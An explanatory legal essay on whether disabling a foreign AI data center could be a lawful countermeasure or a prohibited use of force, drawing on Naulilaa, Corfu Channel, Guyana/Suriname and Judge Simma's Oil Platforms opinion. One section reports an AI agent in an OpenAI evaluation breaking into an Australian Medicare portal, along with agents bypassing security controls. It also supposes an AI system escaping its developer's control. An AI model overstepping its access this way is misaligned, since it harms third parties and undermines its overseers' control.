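# The ban on forcible countermeasures and when disabling a foreign AI data center becomes a use of force

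## What are countermeasures, and why would a state want to disable a foreign data center?

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that one state takes against another to make it stop breaching international law or repair the harm. If one government breaks a treaty, for example, the injured government might freeze its assets even though another treaty protects them. Most disputes between states have no court with automatic authority over them and no police force to enforce a judgment, so injured states keep a limited right of self-help. The International Law Commission (2001), the United Nations body of lawyers that drafts and codifies international law, accepted that right in its commentary on countermeasures but warned that states can easily abuse it, especially when one is much stronger than the other.

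The Commission set out the conditions in its Articles on State Responsibility, usually called the ILC Articles. Courts and governments widely treat them as stating much of customary law, the rules that bind states because states consistently follow them and regard them as law, though the Articles are not a treaty. The final wording is in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). Under Article 22, an act that breaches an obligation to another state is not wrongful to the extent that it is a proper countermeasure against that state. Articles 49 to 54 set out what counts as proper.

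An AI data center houses the specialised computers that companies use to train and run AI models. A state harmed by an AI system in a foreign data center may want to disable the center and defend the act as a countermeasure. Article 50 bars countermeasures that involve force, so that defence depends on how the state disables the center as well as on the harm it suffered.

### What a lawful countermeasure requires

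A state may take countermeasures only if another state has first committed a breach. Under the ILC Articles, a state commits a breach when an act or omission attributable to it violates one of its obligations. Attribution covers the conduct of officials, bodies that exercise governmental authority, and people who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A private AI company normally falls outside these categories, so its misconduct alone does not entitle a foreign government to take countermeasures against the company's home state. The home state must have failed in a duty of its own.

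The injured state judges for itself whether there was a breach. If there was none, the International Law Commission holds it responsible for its countermeasure as a wrongful act, even if it made an honest mistake. It must also aim the measure at the responsible state. A third country can still complain if the measure infringes its own legal rights, but not if its companies merely lose business.

The injured state must next call on the other state to stop the breach and repair the harm, give notice that it has decided on countermeasures, and offer to negotiate. Article 52 lets it skip the notice and the offer when it needs urgent measures to preserve its rights. The commentary gives the example of a government that could empty its foreign bank accounts soon after a warning. For cyber operations, several governments go further and see no need for notice where it would expose sensitive capabilities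 or spoil the measure, according to CCDCOE's *Scenario 06*, a worked legal exercise from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn. Countermeasures have to stop if the breach has ended and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides, unless the responsible state fails to take part in good faith.

A countermeasure must aim to induce the other state to comply with its legal obligations, not to punish it, and must end as soon as that state complies. Disabling a data center to punish its owner or to set back a rival's AI industry is therefore not a countermeasure, however serious the original wrong.

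Article 51 also requires a countermeasure to be proportionate, meaning commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake. The International Law Commission discusses two cases with different outcomes. In the Air Services arbitration, France had refused to let the American airline Pan Am switch to an aircraft of a different size in London, and the United States responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles altogether. The suspension had a heavier economic effect than France's refusal, but the tribunal accepted it because it gave weight to the principle in dispute as well as to the money. In the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case of 1997, Hungary had abandoned a joint project on the Danube, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the river. The International Court of Justice agreed that Hungary was in breach but found the diversion disproportionate,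 because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common river and continued to damage the ecology of the area. A countermeasure need not mirror the breach, although one that concerns a closely related obligation is easier to defend.

Finally, the injured state should choose a reversible measure as far as possible. Under the commentary, a state with several lawful and effective options should choose a reversible one, though some irreversible collateral damage is allowed. The commentary also warns that irreparable damage to the responsible state could amount to punishment, which makes destroying hardware harder to justify as a countermeasure.

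None of this applies to retorsion, an unfriendly act that breaches no obligation. Standard examples are cutting back diplomatic contacts, imposing an embargo that no treaty forbids, and ending voluntary aid. A government can do these things for any reason, even if the other state has breached nothing and no demand has been made. Retorsion is the legally safe option, but it is often weak because a host government that can live without the aid or trade has little reason to give way.

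### Four thresholds

Four legal categories describe how serious an operation against another state is.

*Sovereignty* is a state's exclusive authority over its own territory, including the computers there. Governments disagree about when a remote intrusion violates it, and *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) sorts them into three groups. France and the African Union treat any unauthorised access as a violation. Most Western states treat an intrusion as a violation if it causes physical damage or loss of functionality (equipment stops working without visible damage), or interferes with inherently governmental functions, as does the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations. The United Kingdom does not accept that a separate rule of sovereignty has yet formed for cyberspace, and the United States has avoided taking a position.

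*Non-intervention* bars one state from coercing another over matters the other may decide freely, such as its elections. A national position paper in the Cyber Policy Portal's database defines coercion as compelling a state to do, or refrain from doing, something against its will, but describes the exact definition as unsettled. Canada's 2022 position, in CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention*, requires that the activity aim at the target's inherently sovereign functions and have coercive effects.

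Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or *use of force*. Bombing a building clearly counts as a use of force, but there is no agreement on the least serious act that would.

An *armed attack* triggers the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter. The International Court of Justice counts only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks, so some uses of force fall below that threshold.

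| What the victim has suffered | What it may do in reply |
|---|---|
| An unfriendly act that breaches nothing | Retorsion |
| A violation of sovereignty | Retorsion; countermeasures without force |
| A prohibited intervention | The same |
| A use of force in the gap | The same, on the prevailing view |
| An armed attack | All of these, and necessary and proportionate force in self-defence |

The thresholds rise unevenly because each test has different criteria. Force always counts as intervention too, according to the same national position paper, while a violation of sovereignty alone may involve no coercion. CCDCOE's *Scenario 03*, about an operation that blacks out a power grid, therefore applies each test separately to the same facts. *Sovereignty in the Age of Cyber* notes that the vast majority of cyber operations fall short of force and fit poorly within the traditional rule on intervention,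 so the lowest threshold, violation of sovereignty, is used most in practice.

A government considering action against a foreign data center has to classify both the harm it has suffered and its own planned reply. The first classification determines which replies are open to it, and the second determines whether its reply needs an excuse and whether the law of countermeasures can supply one. On the British view, a quiet intrusion that coerces nobody and breaks nothing may need no excuse, while on the French view the same intrusion is unlawful from the moment of entry unless it meets the conditions for a countermeasure.

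### The parts of an AI data center

The most expensive parts are the accelerators, chips built to do the arithmetic of AI models quickly. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports on a University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory study that estimated the size of eleven large sites in the United States and China. Project Rainier in Indiana, which serves the AI company Anthropic, runs the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors on about 751 megawatts (MW), and the Stargate site in Texas draws about 295 MW. A standard cabinet holds 32 accelerators.

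The chips in an AI data center run on electricity and turn all of it into heat. A rack of accelerators consumes between 30 and 250 kilowatts, and any rack above 100 kilowatts needs liquid cooling. If the cooling fails, the operator has to shut the machines down quickly or risk damaging them. An outsider can therefore disable the chips without touching them, by attacking the power supply, the coolant supply, or the software that controls either.

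Network links are the cables and switches that connect the site to the rest of the world. If someone cuts them, every machine inside still works, but an AI system running there can no longer reach computers elsewhere. The last part is the model weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who holds these files can copy them. Kurosaki notes that a developer cannot recall weights once they have left its control. Wiping one site also achieves little if another copy is running elsewhere.

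Many sites have tenants with no connection to the system causing the trouble. Cloud companies build at large scale and rent out the capacity, so a bank, a ministry and an AI developer may share a building, its power supply and its network connections. In March 2026, Iran targeted two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain. Help Net Security reports that regional outages followed, which gives some idea of the consequences of damaging a shared site.

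### The Medicare portal

The question became less hypothetical in 2026, when an AI system run by a company in one country broke into a government computer in another. In an internal evaluation, the American developer OpenAI had asked an AI agent (a model that can use tools and act by itself) to research public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, on 18 June American time, it got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened both public and non-public files. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) also reported this breach.

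In an email quoted by Information Age, OpenAI said the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created one small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or credentials, deleted data or kept a way back in. Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* reported that the portal held aggregate statistics, separate from individual claims. OpenAI notified the Australian government only after 84 days, in an email to a public mailbox, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the incident on 24 September. Live Science also reported that the agent got into three other government systems, but TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* treated this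 as unconfirmed.

This harm was far below a use of force, since nobody was hurt and nothing broke. Even if a state had done the same thing deliberately, those who judge violations of sovereignty by their effects would probably struggle to find one. OpenAI is also a private company, so its acts are not automatically those of the United States. Australia had no case for disabling anything. Its published 2020 position, which the CCDCOE reproduces, is also that countermeasures in cyberspace cannot amount to a use of force.

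Only two facts would have to change for the incident to give a state a motive to disable a foreign data center. The harm would have to be lasting damage rather than a test file, and the home government would have to know and decline to step in. Live Science reports that OpenAI has since said its agents have affected dozens of third parties by bypassing security controls or causing other problems. Rivalry is another motive, since some strategists have proposed that states deter each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them.

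### An invented case

Suppose an AI system in a data center is no longer under its developer's control and is damaging another country's networks. The government of the country where the data center is located (the host state) knows what is happening and refuses to stop it. The country suffering the damage (the acting state) is considering whether to disable the data center.

The hypothetical site draws 100 MW and holds 50,000 accelerators at $30,000 each, so the chips alone cost $1.5 billion. It draws 2 kW per accelerator, close to the figure of about 1.6 kW that estimates for Project Rainier imply, so its proportions are realistic, and its size is modest. A regional hospital records system runs on 5% of the site's capacity, which is 2,500 accelerators or 5 MW.

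This discussion assumes that the host state's breach is established, though that would be contested in a real dispute. The most likely ground is due diligence, the duty of a state not to knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states, which the International Court of Justice stated in the Corfu Channel case of 1949. CCDCOE lists a dozen governments that treat the duty as binding for cyber operations, among them Australia, France, Germany and Japan, while Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Canada have described it as a voluntary norm or an unsettled question. According to an analysis in Just Security, the duty "arguably" extends to AI agents that companies develop or deploy on a state's territory. If the duty is binding, the host state cannot excuse itself by pleading that its own laws keep it out of private facilities.

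Assume also that the acting state has demanded an end to the harm and the host state has refused. The first two conditions for a countermeasure are then met, and the other three, purpose, proportionality and reversibility, depend on what the acting state does next. In the CCDCOE exercise, a state responds to a breach of due diligence by flooding government servers with traffic, and the population loses access to online prescriptions, tax returns and transport tickets. Those losses count against proportionality because the services had nothing to do with the breach. The hospital complicates the acting state's choice for the same reason, since its records are unrelated to the host state's breach.

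## What does Article 50 rule out, and how firm is the ban on force?

A state taking countermeasures must still honour the obligations to the wrongdoer listed in Article 50, and the wrongdoer's earlier breach does not excuse violating them. The International Law Commission (2007), in the final commentary in its yearbook for 2001, called these obligations "sacrosanct" with respect to countermeasures. The examples in the table come from the invented case.

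| Clause | Obligation that countermeasures may not affect | A reply that it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 50(1)(a) | To refrain from the threat or use of force | Bombing the data center, or threatening to |
| 50(1)(b) | To protect fundamental human rights | Torturing the host state's nationals to put pressure on it |
| 50(1)(c) | To obey humanitarian rules that prohibit reprisals | Mistreating prisoners of war |
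| 50(1)(d) | To obey other peremptory norms | Any act of genocide or slavery |
| 50(2)(a) | To follow a settlement procedure that covers the dispute | Boycotting an arbitration that a treaty requires |
| 50(2)(b) | To respect the inviolability of diplomats, consuls, their premises and files | Searching the host state's embassy for evidence |

Paragraph 1 protects obligations that the International Law Commission thought too basic to suspend. Clause (d) leaves room for peremptory norms that states come to recognise later. Paragraph 2 keeps open the channels through which two governments can settle their dispute. If a state could suspend an arbitration clause as a countermeasure, it could stop the arbitrators from deciding whether the countermeasure was lawful. The acting state may expel the host state's ambassador or break off relations as retorsion, but it must leave the embassy and its archives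 alone because, the Commission warned, diplomats would otherwise in effect become hostages for their governments' conduct.

Other treaties can remove further options. Members of the World Trade Organization, for example, need its authorisation before suspending trade concessions in response to another member ignoring a ruling. An acting state that prefers trade pressure to sabotage therefore has to check its trade agreements as well as Article 50.

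Clause (a) matters most for a data center, but it does not define force. It refers to the obligation "as embodied in the Charter of the United Nations", which means Article 2(4) and the rest of the Charter's rules on force. The omission was deliberate. The commentary in the United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) explains that the ILC Articles cover the consequences of a breach and leave it to other rules to determine what counts as one. The ban on forcible countermeasures is therefore only as clear as the meaning of "force" in the Charter. Two lawyers who agree about Article 50 can still disagree about whether a state may remotely wipe a server, if only one of them thinks the wipe is force.

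### Armed reprisals before the Charter

International law once allowed states to respond to a breach with force, which clause (a) now forbids. The International Law Commission noted that "reprisals" traditionally covered any otherwise unlawful act of self-help in response to a breach, including force. Today the word usually refers to acts during an armed conflict, and "countermeasures" covers the other acts it once included, except those involving force.

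The leading case on the older law began in October 1914 at Naulilaa, a Portuguese border post in Angola, where Portuguese troops killed a German official and two officers. Portugal was still neutral in the First World War. Quimbee's *The Naulilaa Case (Port. v. F.R.G.)*, a summary for law students, attributes the killings to a series of miscommunications, including poor translation. The governor of German South-West Africa, now Namibia, responded with attacks on Portuguese positions. According to the award, *Arbitrage entre le Portugal et l'Allemagne* (1929), his forces destroyed the fort at Cuangar on 31 October and several smaller posts during November. An expedition then captured Naulilaa on 18 December after a hard fight and left the next day. The abstract of *L'affaire Naulilaa entre le Portugal et l'Allemagne, 1914-1933* (2013), a political history of the case, puts the total at six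 forts.

Portuguese troops then retreated and gave up a large area. The history *Naulila 1914. World War I in Angola and International Law* describes how African forces, above all the Kwanyama under King Mandume, drove the weakened colonial army out of southern Angola. Portugal sent an expedition in 1915 to retake the territory, and after the war it claimed compensation for all of these consequences. Germany replied that it had carried out legitimate reprisals.

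In 1928 three Swiss arbitrators rejected that defence. They accepted that a state could lawfully take reprisals, but only in response to a breach of international law, after an unsuccessful demand for redress, and in reasonable proportion to the wrong. Germany met none of these conditions. The killings had arisen from a misunderstanding, Germany had not demanded redress before it attacked, and six attacks were out of all proportion to one incident.

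The arbitrators did not hold that armed reprisals were unlawful in themselves. Their reasoning implies that a single limited attack might have been legal if Portugal had committed a real breach and refused to make amends. The modern law of countermeasures keeps their requirements of a prior breach, a demand and proportionality, but not the permission to use force. A government can still cite Naulilaa on how to take a countermeasure, but not as authority for a small, well-announced strike on a data center.

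### The British minesweepers in the Corfu Channel

The first test after the Charter arose in the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. An Albanian battery had fired on British warships there in May 1946. On 22 October, Britain sent four warships through, and two struck mines in Albanian waters, with serious loss of life. Britain then announced that it would sweep the channel. Albania refused to allow this in its territorial waters, and the international mine clearance board had approved a sweep only if Albania agreed. The Royal Navy went ahead anyway on 12 and 13 November, with an aircraft carrier and cruisers standing by.

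Britain admitted before the International Court of Justice (1949) that Albania had not consented to the minesweeping and that the operation was not innocent passage, the right of foreign ships to pass peacefully through another state's waters. It argued mainly that the operation was urgent, because the mines were evidence of a crime and whoever had laid them, or the Albanian authorities, might remove them without a trace. British lawyers first defended the operation as a special kind of intervention, to secure evidence for an international court, and then as self-protection or self-help.

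The Court rejected both versions. It regarded the supposed right of intervention as "the manifestation of a policy of force" that had led to serious abuses and that only the most powerful states could use. On self-help, it held that respect for territorial sovereignty was an essential foundation of international relations. The judges unanimously found that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty, according to the International Court of Justice's summary of the judgment, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949).

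The Court found the sweep unlawful even though most of the other facts favoured Britain. It held Albania responsible for the explosions and treated Albania's complete failure to do its duty afterwards as an extenuating circumstance. It also found that the covering fleet had stayed at a distance and was not there to put political pressure on Albania. On this reasoning, the acting state in the invented case would not be entitled to send agents into the data center to secure logs before the host state could delete them, even though it would have a real grievance and a good reason to hurry.

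In the same judgment, the court found nothing unlawful in the October voyage, even though the crews were at action stations and Britain meant to show enough force to deter Albania from firing again. Britain had a right to sail through the strait, which Albania had unjustly denied, but it had no comparable right to sweep mines in Albanian waters.

The International Law Commission cites the minesweeping passage as authority for the ban on forcible countermeasures. The passage supports the ban less directly than this citation implies, because the Court found a violation of sovereignty but did not hold that Britain had breached Article 2(4). The judgment is good authority against armed self-help on another state's territory, but it does not help identify the least serious act that counts as force.

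### Declarations, condemnations and drafts

In 1970, the UN General Assembly adopted the Friendly Relations Declaration, its statement of the basic principles of the Charter. Under the Declaration, states must refrain from "acts of reprisal involving the use of force". Thirty-five states from both sides of the Cold War made a similar commitment in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975.

The Commission's commentary also cites seven Security Council resolutions. The clearest is Resolution 188 of 1964, adopted after a British air attack on a fort at Harib in Yemen, which condemned reprisals in general as incompatible with the purposes and principles of the United Nations. Five of the others condemned Israeli attacks on Syria, Lebanon and Tunisia between the 1950s and the 1980s. Resolution 1322 of 2000 is a weaker example, since it concerned violence in Jerusalem and the occupied Palestinian territories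 rather than a reprisal by one state against another. The commentary also cites a 1986 General Assembly resolution on the American bombing of Libya.

Political bodies choose which attacks to condemn, and most of these resolutions concern one country, so they are poor evidence of how evenly the rule has been applied. But they do show that the Council would not accept retaliation as a justification, even from Britain, a permanent member.

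The Commission's drafts always excluded force, but they changed on other kinds of pressure. The 1996 draft had a separate clause against extreme economic or political coercion designed to endanger the wrongdoing state's territorial integrity or political independence. That clause was hard to apply because every countermeasure is meant to coerce to some degree, and the draft did not say when pressure became extreme. The Commission dropped the clause before adopting the final Articles in 2001.

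As a result, Article 50 sets no specific upper limit on economic pressure. A state that cuts off a rival's supply of AI chips in breach of a treaty has to show that the measure, however severe, is proportionate and respects the other clauses. The 1996 text also helps to interpret clause (a). If the drafters had thought that "force" already included economic coercion, they would have had little reason to ban extreme coercion separately. Cutting off a data center's supply of parts is therefore very unlikely to be a forcible countermeasure, even if it eventually stops the center as completely as a bomb would.

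### The order to the oil rig

An arbitral tribunal applied the ban directly in *Guyana/Suriname*, a maritime boundary dispute that ended in 2007. Guyana had allowed the company CGX to explore for oil in seabed that Suriname also claimed. Shortly after midnight on 3 June 2000, two Surinamese gunboats approached the company's drilling rig, the C.E. Thornton, and shone searchlights on it. An officer ordered the rig by radio to leave within 12 hours or face the consequences. When the crew asked for more time, he gave them 24 hours. The managers on board decided they had no choice, and the rig left.

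The witnesses disagreed about how serious this was. The rig supervisor testified that he understood the gunboats would feel free to use armed force, and that he had never heard of a similar eviction in more than forty years in the industry. The Surinamese commander said he would definitely not have used force, because he had neither orders nor suitable weapons. One gunboat captain saw it as little different from the patrols on which he regularly sent away unlicensed fishermen.

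The tribunal preferred the evidence from the rig. It accepted that officials may use force in law enforcement if the force is unavoidable, reasonable and necessary, but found that this operation "seemed more akin to a threat of military action". It therefore held that Suriname had unlawfully threatened force. The commander's actual intentions and weapons did not change that finding, and neither did the fact that he had spoken to the crew of a commercial rig and not to the government of Guyana.

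Suriname also argued that even if its order was unlawful, it was a countermeasure against Guyana's own breach in authorising drilling in a disputed area. The tribunal rejected this in a single paragraph. It said that the ban on using force in countermeasures was a well-established principle, relying on Article 50(1)(a), the Commission's commentary and the Friendly Relations Declaration. It did not ask whether the order was proportionate to Guyana's conduct, because a threat of force could not be a lawful countermeasure at all.

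The ban covers threats as well as the use of force. An ultimatum to shut down the data center by Friday or see it destroyed would fall outside the law of countermeasures even if the acting state never attacked, and probably even if it sent the ultimatum to the operator instead of the host government. A state entitled to use force in self-defence may still announce that it will do so because, as the tribunal noted, the International Court of Justice treats a threat as illegal when the force itself would be illegal.

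The law enforcement argument would be even harder to make for a data center than it was for the rig. Suriname at least had a claim to the seabed and therefore some basis for policing it. A foreign government has no police powers inside the host state unless the host state grants them.

The tribunal also noted that Suriname could have used the compulsory procedures of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, including a request for urgent interim orders. A state threatened by a foreign AI system may have no comparable procedures available. Forcible countermeasures would probably still be prohibited, since the tribunal rejected Suriname's defence because it involved a threat of force, rather than because Suriname had not used those procedures.

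The award has weaknesses as a precedent. The International Law Observer's *Guyana Suriname Arbitration under the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention* calls the tribunal's exercise of jurisdiction controversial, because a tribunal set up under the law of the sea decided a claim under the UN Charter. The criticism does not extend to the tribunal's account of countermeasures. Guyana also gained little in practice from winning the claim. The tribunal refused compensation because Guyana had not proved its losses, and it saw no need to forbid further threats, since the award gave Guyana undisputed title to the area.

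### Does the ban cover minor force?

Lawyers generally agree that the prohibition of aggression, the most serious form of illegal force, is a peremptory norm, but they disagree about whether all of Article 2(4) of the UN Charter has that status. In the 1986 Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice quoted an earlier statement by the International Law Commission that the Charter's prohibition of force was a conspicuous example of a peremptory norm. However, the Commission's non-exhaustive list of peremptory norms from 2022 included the prohibition of aggression but not the broader prohibition of force.

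One argument against the broader view is that a state can invite foreign troops to fight on its territory. If consent can make force lawful, the ban does not seem to be a rule that states can never depart from. The usual reply is that Article 2(4) prohibits force against another state, and force that the state has requested is not against it. On that view, the ban does not apply to requested force, so using such force does not depart from it.

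Whether the ban on force is peremptory makes no difference for countermeasures. Clause (a) protects the Charter obligation not to use force either way, and clause (d) covers "other" peremptory norms. The International Law Commission explained that clause (d) does not qualify the clauses before it. Clause (a) would also be redundant if it covered only aggression, because clause (d) would already rule that out.

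The Nicaragua judgment supports the same conclusion. The Court distinguished armed attacks from "less grave forms" of force and looked to the Friendly Relations Declaration for the rules on the latter, quoting passages including the ban on forcible reprisals. The prevailing view is therefore that a state may not respond with force to another state's minor use of force, although Judge Bruno Simma of the same court disagreed in 2003.

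The ban depends on the type of measure, not the amount of damage. Suppose agents of the acting state smash ten of the 50,000 accelerators in the invented data center, and this counts as force. The loss is $300,000, or 0.02% of the chips' value, but the countermeasures defence fails without any inquiry into proportionality. If the acting state instead remotely pauses all 50,000 for a day, and this does not count as force, the defence remains available, though the state would still have to justify the effect on the hospital and meet the other conditions. A government that expects to rely on countermeasures therefore has a strong incentive to choose methods that are clearly not force, even if they disrupt more of the site.

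Whether the whole ban on force is peremptory, or only the ban on aggression, does matter for other excuses. Under Article 26, no excuse in the ILC Articles can justify violating a peremptory norm. That includes necessity, the plea that a state had no other way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. If only the ban on aggression is peremptory, a state that used minor force could at least try to argue necessity, though it still could not justify the act as a countermeasure.

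### How widely courts and states accept the ban

The General Assembly took note of the ILC Articles in December 2001 and commended them to governments, but left open whether to adopt them in some other form. It repeated that formula in 2004, 2007 and 2010. Since the Articles are not a treaty, a state that rejects Article 50 can say it never agreed to it.

Courts have nevertheless used the Articles widely. The United Nations counted 154 instances, up to the end of January 2010, in which international courts, tribunals and other bodies referred to the Articles or their commentary. However, only four of the decisions in its collection appear under Article 50, and only one of those, *Guyana/Suriname*, dealt with force. The other three concern reprisals against civilians, exchanges of prisoners of war, and a trade dispute between an American company and Mexico. The case law on clause (a) itself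 is therefore consistent but limited.

The evidence from states is broader. The General Assembly adopted the Friendly Relations Declaration without a vote, and the International Court of Justice held in Nicaragua that states' acceptance of the text indicated what they regarded as binding law. Australia applied the ban on forcible countermeasures to cyberspace in its 2020 position. Governments that strike back also tend to avoid the word reprisal. Israel called its 1985 raid on the Palestine Liberation Organization's headquarters in Tunisia self-defence, and the United States said the same of its 1986 bombing of Libya. In the Court's view, a state that defends its conduct by claiming an exception to a rule confirms the rule. Governments may still be carrying out reprisals under another name, which is a fair criticism of how well the ban works. But it does not give a state a legal argument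 for forcible countermeasures, since hardly any government openly claims a right to them.

The status of the Articles also matters less for force than for the other limits on countermeasures. A government that rejected the Articles entirely would still be bound by the UN Charter, a treaty with almost universal membership. It could perhaps dispute the duty to give notice or to choose a reversible measure. But to defend a strike on a data center, it would have to show either that the strike was not force under Article 2(4) of the Charter or that the Charter allowed that use of force.

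## What did Judge Simma argue in Oil Platforms, and how far does his view reach?

Bruno Simma, a German judge at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), argued in 2003 that a state may use limited force against an attack too small to count as an armed attack. He wrote this in a case about American strikes on Iranian oil platforms. A government that wanted to use minor force against a data center without having suffered an armed attack would almost certainly cite him. His opinion would rarely help it, because he was writing about stopping an attack in progress and he considered the American strikes illegal.

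### The tankers and the oil platforms

Iran and Iraq were at war from 1980 to 1988, and from 1984 ships of many countries came under attack in the Persian Gulf. According to the ICJ's judgment in *Oil Platforms* (2003), Kuwait asked for foreign protection and put eleven ships under the American flag, and the United States Navy escorted them. On 16 October 1987 a missile hit one of these ships, the tanker Sea Isle City, near Kuwait harbour and injured six crew members.

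The United States blamed Iran. Three days later, four American destroyers radioed a warning to workers at Iran's Reshadat offshore oil complex, then destroyed a platform with gunfire and explosives. They also severely damaged a second platform that was not in the original plan. On 14 April 1988 the American warship Samuel B. Roberts struck a mine near Bahrain, injuring ten sailors. Four days later the United States attacked two more complexes, Salman and Nasr, in a larger operation that also destroyed two Iranian frigates. Iran said both complexes were out of action for about four years. After each strike the United States told the UN Security Council that it had acted in self-defence.

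Iran sued the United States in 1992 under their 1955 treaty of friendship and commerce. The treaty protected freedom of commerce between them but allowed either side to take measures necessary to protect its essential security interests. The Court held that this exception could not cover an unlawful use of force, so it had to decide whether the strikes were lawful self-defence.

The United States had to prove that Iran had carried out an armed attack on it, and the Court found the proof too weak. Nobody had recovered fragments of the missile that hit the Sea Isle City, and the satellite pictures of the supposed launch sites were unclear. The main witness, a Kuwaiti officer, gave his statement ten years later. He had seen a missile pass overhead but had not seen it launch or hit the ship. The evidence about the mine that hit the Samuel B. Roberts was better, since mine-clearing teams found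 other mines nearby with Iranian serial numbers. The Court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", because Iraq was laying mines as well.

The Court did not think that the incidents before the first strike together amounted to an armed attack, even if Iran was responsible for all of them. A missile fired from more than 100 km away could not have been aimed at one particular ship, and nothing showed that Iran had laid its mines specifically for American vessels. When it considered the Samuel B. Roberts, however, the Court did not rule out that mining a single warship could be an armed attack, so the threshold may be lower than "most grave forms" of force suggests.

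The strikes also failed the other tests of self-defence. The United States had complained to Iran repeatedly about mines but never about military activity on the platforms, which suggested to the judges that attacking the platforms was not necessary. They also noted that American forces treated the second Reshadat platform as a "target of opportunity". The October strike might have been proportionate if it had been necessary. The April operation was out of proportion to the damage to one ship, which did not sink and whose crew all survived.

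The ICJ decided by fourteen votes to two that the treaty's security exception did not justify the strikes. But it found that the strikes had not breached the treaty, because Reshadat was under repair in October 1987 and an American embargo had ended direct oil trade by April 1988. Kooijmans (2003), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Kooijmans*, therefore described the finding on the security exception as an obiter dictum, a remark not needed to decide the claim. A government that dislikes the Court's account of self-defence can call that account obiter too, though it largely follows the Nicaragua judgment.

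### Simma's two levels of hostile action

Simma (2003), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Simma*, agreed that the strikes were unjustified but thought the majority was too timid and should have stated plainly that they violated the UN Charter's ban on force. He quoted with approval the Corfu Channel judgment's condemnation of armed self-help and regretted that his colleagues had not written as forcefully. He was writing in the year of the invasion of Iraq and was not trying to loosen the ban.

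The majority said that the United States could claim self-defence only if it had suffered an armed attack. A reader could conclude that the victim of a smaller attack may not use force at all, even while the attack is going on. Simma rejected this implication and thought that a state could undoubtedly take "strictly defensive military action" against incidents like the ones involving the two ships.

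He therefore distinguished two levels of hostile military action. An armed attack gives a state the full right of self-defence, including help from allies, while a smaller use of force gives it only a narrower right to defend itself, with more limited means. Simma had already published this view in a 1984 textbook written with the Austrian lawyer Alfred Verdross.

Simma cited the ICJ's 1986 Nicaragua judgment in support. The United States had armed rebels against the Nicaraguan government and claimed to be defending El Salvador, whose own rebels had received weapons through Nicaragua. The ICJ held that supplying weapons to rebels was not an armed attack, so the United States had no right of collective self-defence. In paragraph 249 it added that a use of force less grave than an armed attack could not entitle other states to take "collective counter-measures involving the use of force". Nicaragua's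 alleged acts could only have justified "proportionate counter-measures" by the victim state.

Simma focused on the contrast between these two statements. The Court had just denied other states the right to respond with force, and then said what the victim itself could do. Because the whole passage was about military responses, he argued, the Court must have meant that the victim could use limited defensive force, not only peaceful measures.

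He attached several conditions to this right. Only the victim may use it, so allies may not join in. The victim must act immediately, and the requirements of necessity and proportionality apply in "a particularly strict way". The force must also aim to eliminate the specific source of the harm. In the Gulf, that meant protecting the ships under attack during the incidents themselves.

The American strikes met none of these aims. They came three and four days after the incidents, in other places, against installations that had not fired the missile or laid the mine. Simma thought Iranians on the platforms had probably watched passing ships, and he accepted that the United States might have been right to link that information to the attacks. He still found the platforms "too remote" from the incidents "in every sense of this word". The American evidence included sensible military reasons for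 choosing them but no sign that anyone had considered what self-defence required. He wrote that the United States had either decided that enough was enough or used the incidents to teach Iran a broader lesson.

Simma also rejected some lawyers' argument that a series of attacks, each too small to count as an armed attack, can together amount to one. The majority had considered the incidents cumulatively without deciding whether this was possible in principle, but Simma saw no such "qualitative jump" in the law. On his view, a state that suffers twenty small attacks may repel each of them but may not combine them to justify one large strike.

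### Defence is different from a countermeasure

In a footnote, Simma addressed the apparent conflict between his opinion and Article 50, acknowledging that the International Law Commission had strictly excluded force from its concept of countermeasures. He used the word for defensive measures that stop an attack, whereas the Commission used it for measures that put pressure on a state to comply with its obligations.

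Suppose a gunboat is shelling a tanker. If the tanker's escort sinks the gunboat to stop the shelling, that is the kind of force Simma considered lawful. If the escort's government instead sinks a different gunboat the next morning to persuade the other side to respect shipping, it is taking a forcible countermeasure, which Simma would have called illegal even if the damage were the same.

Other lawyers often blur this distinction. *Responding to Hostile Cyber Operations* (Schmitt and Johnson, 2021) presents Simma as suggesting that "forcible countermeasures" might be lawful below the level of an armed attack, although it also quotes his own description, "defensive military action". The term "forcible countermeasures" makes his view seem broader than it is, because it suggests that a state could use a little force to enforce any obligation.

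The more serious difficulty is reconciling Simma's view with the Charter. Earlier in his opinion, he wrote that armed force which does not qualify as self-defence breaches Article 2(4), adding *tertium non datur* ("no third possibility exists"). Defensive force below the level of Article 51 looks very much like a third possibility. The two passages are consistent only if this lower level is itself a form of self-defence with tighter limits, and his remark that the victim of a smaller attack "may of course defend itself" suggests he meant this. But Article 51 mentions self-defence only in response to an armed attack. Simma could have argued that the "inherent" right it mentions is older and wider than the article, but he did not explain where the narrower right comes from.

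### How strong is his reading of Nicaragua?

Paragraph 249 has a simpler reading. The ICJ had to decide what the United States could do as a third state, and it said that the United States could not use force. It also said that any right to respond belonged to El Salvador and the other alleged victims. The words "involving the use of force" appear in the statement about third states but not in the one about victims. If the judges had meant to recognise a new right to use force, one would expect them to have said so.

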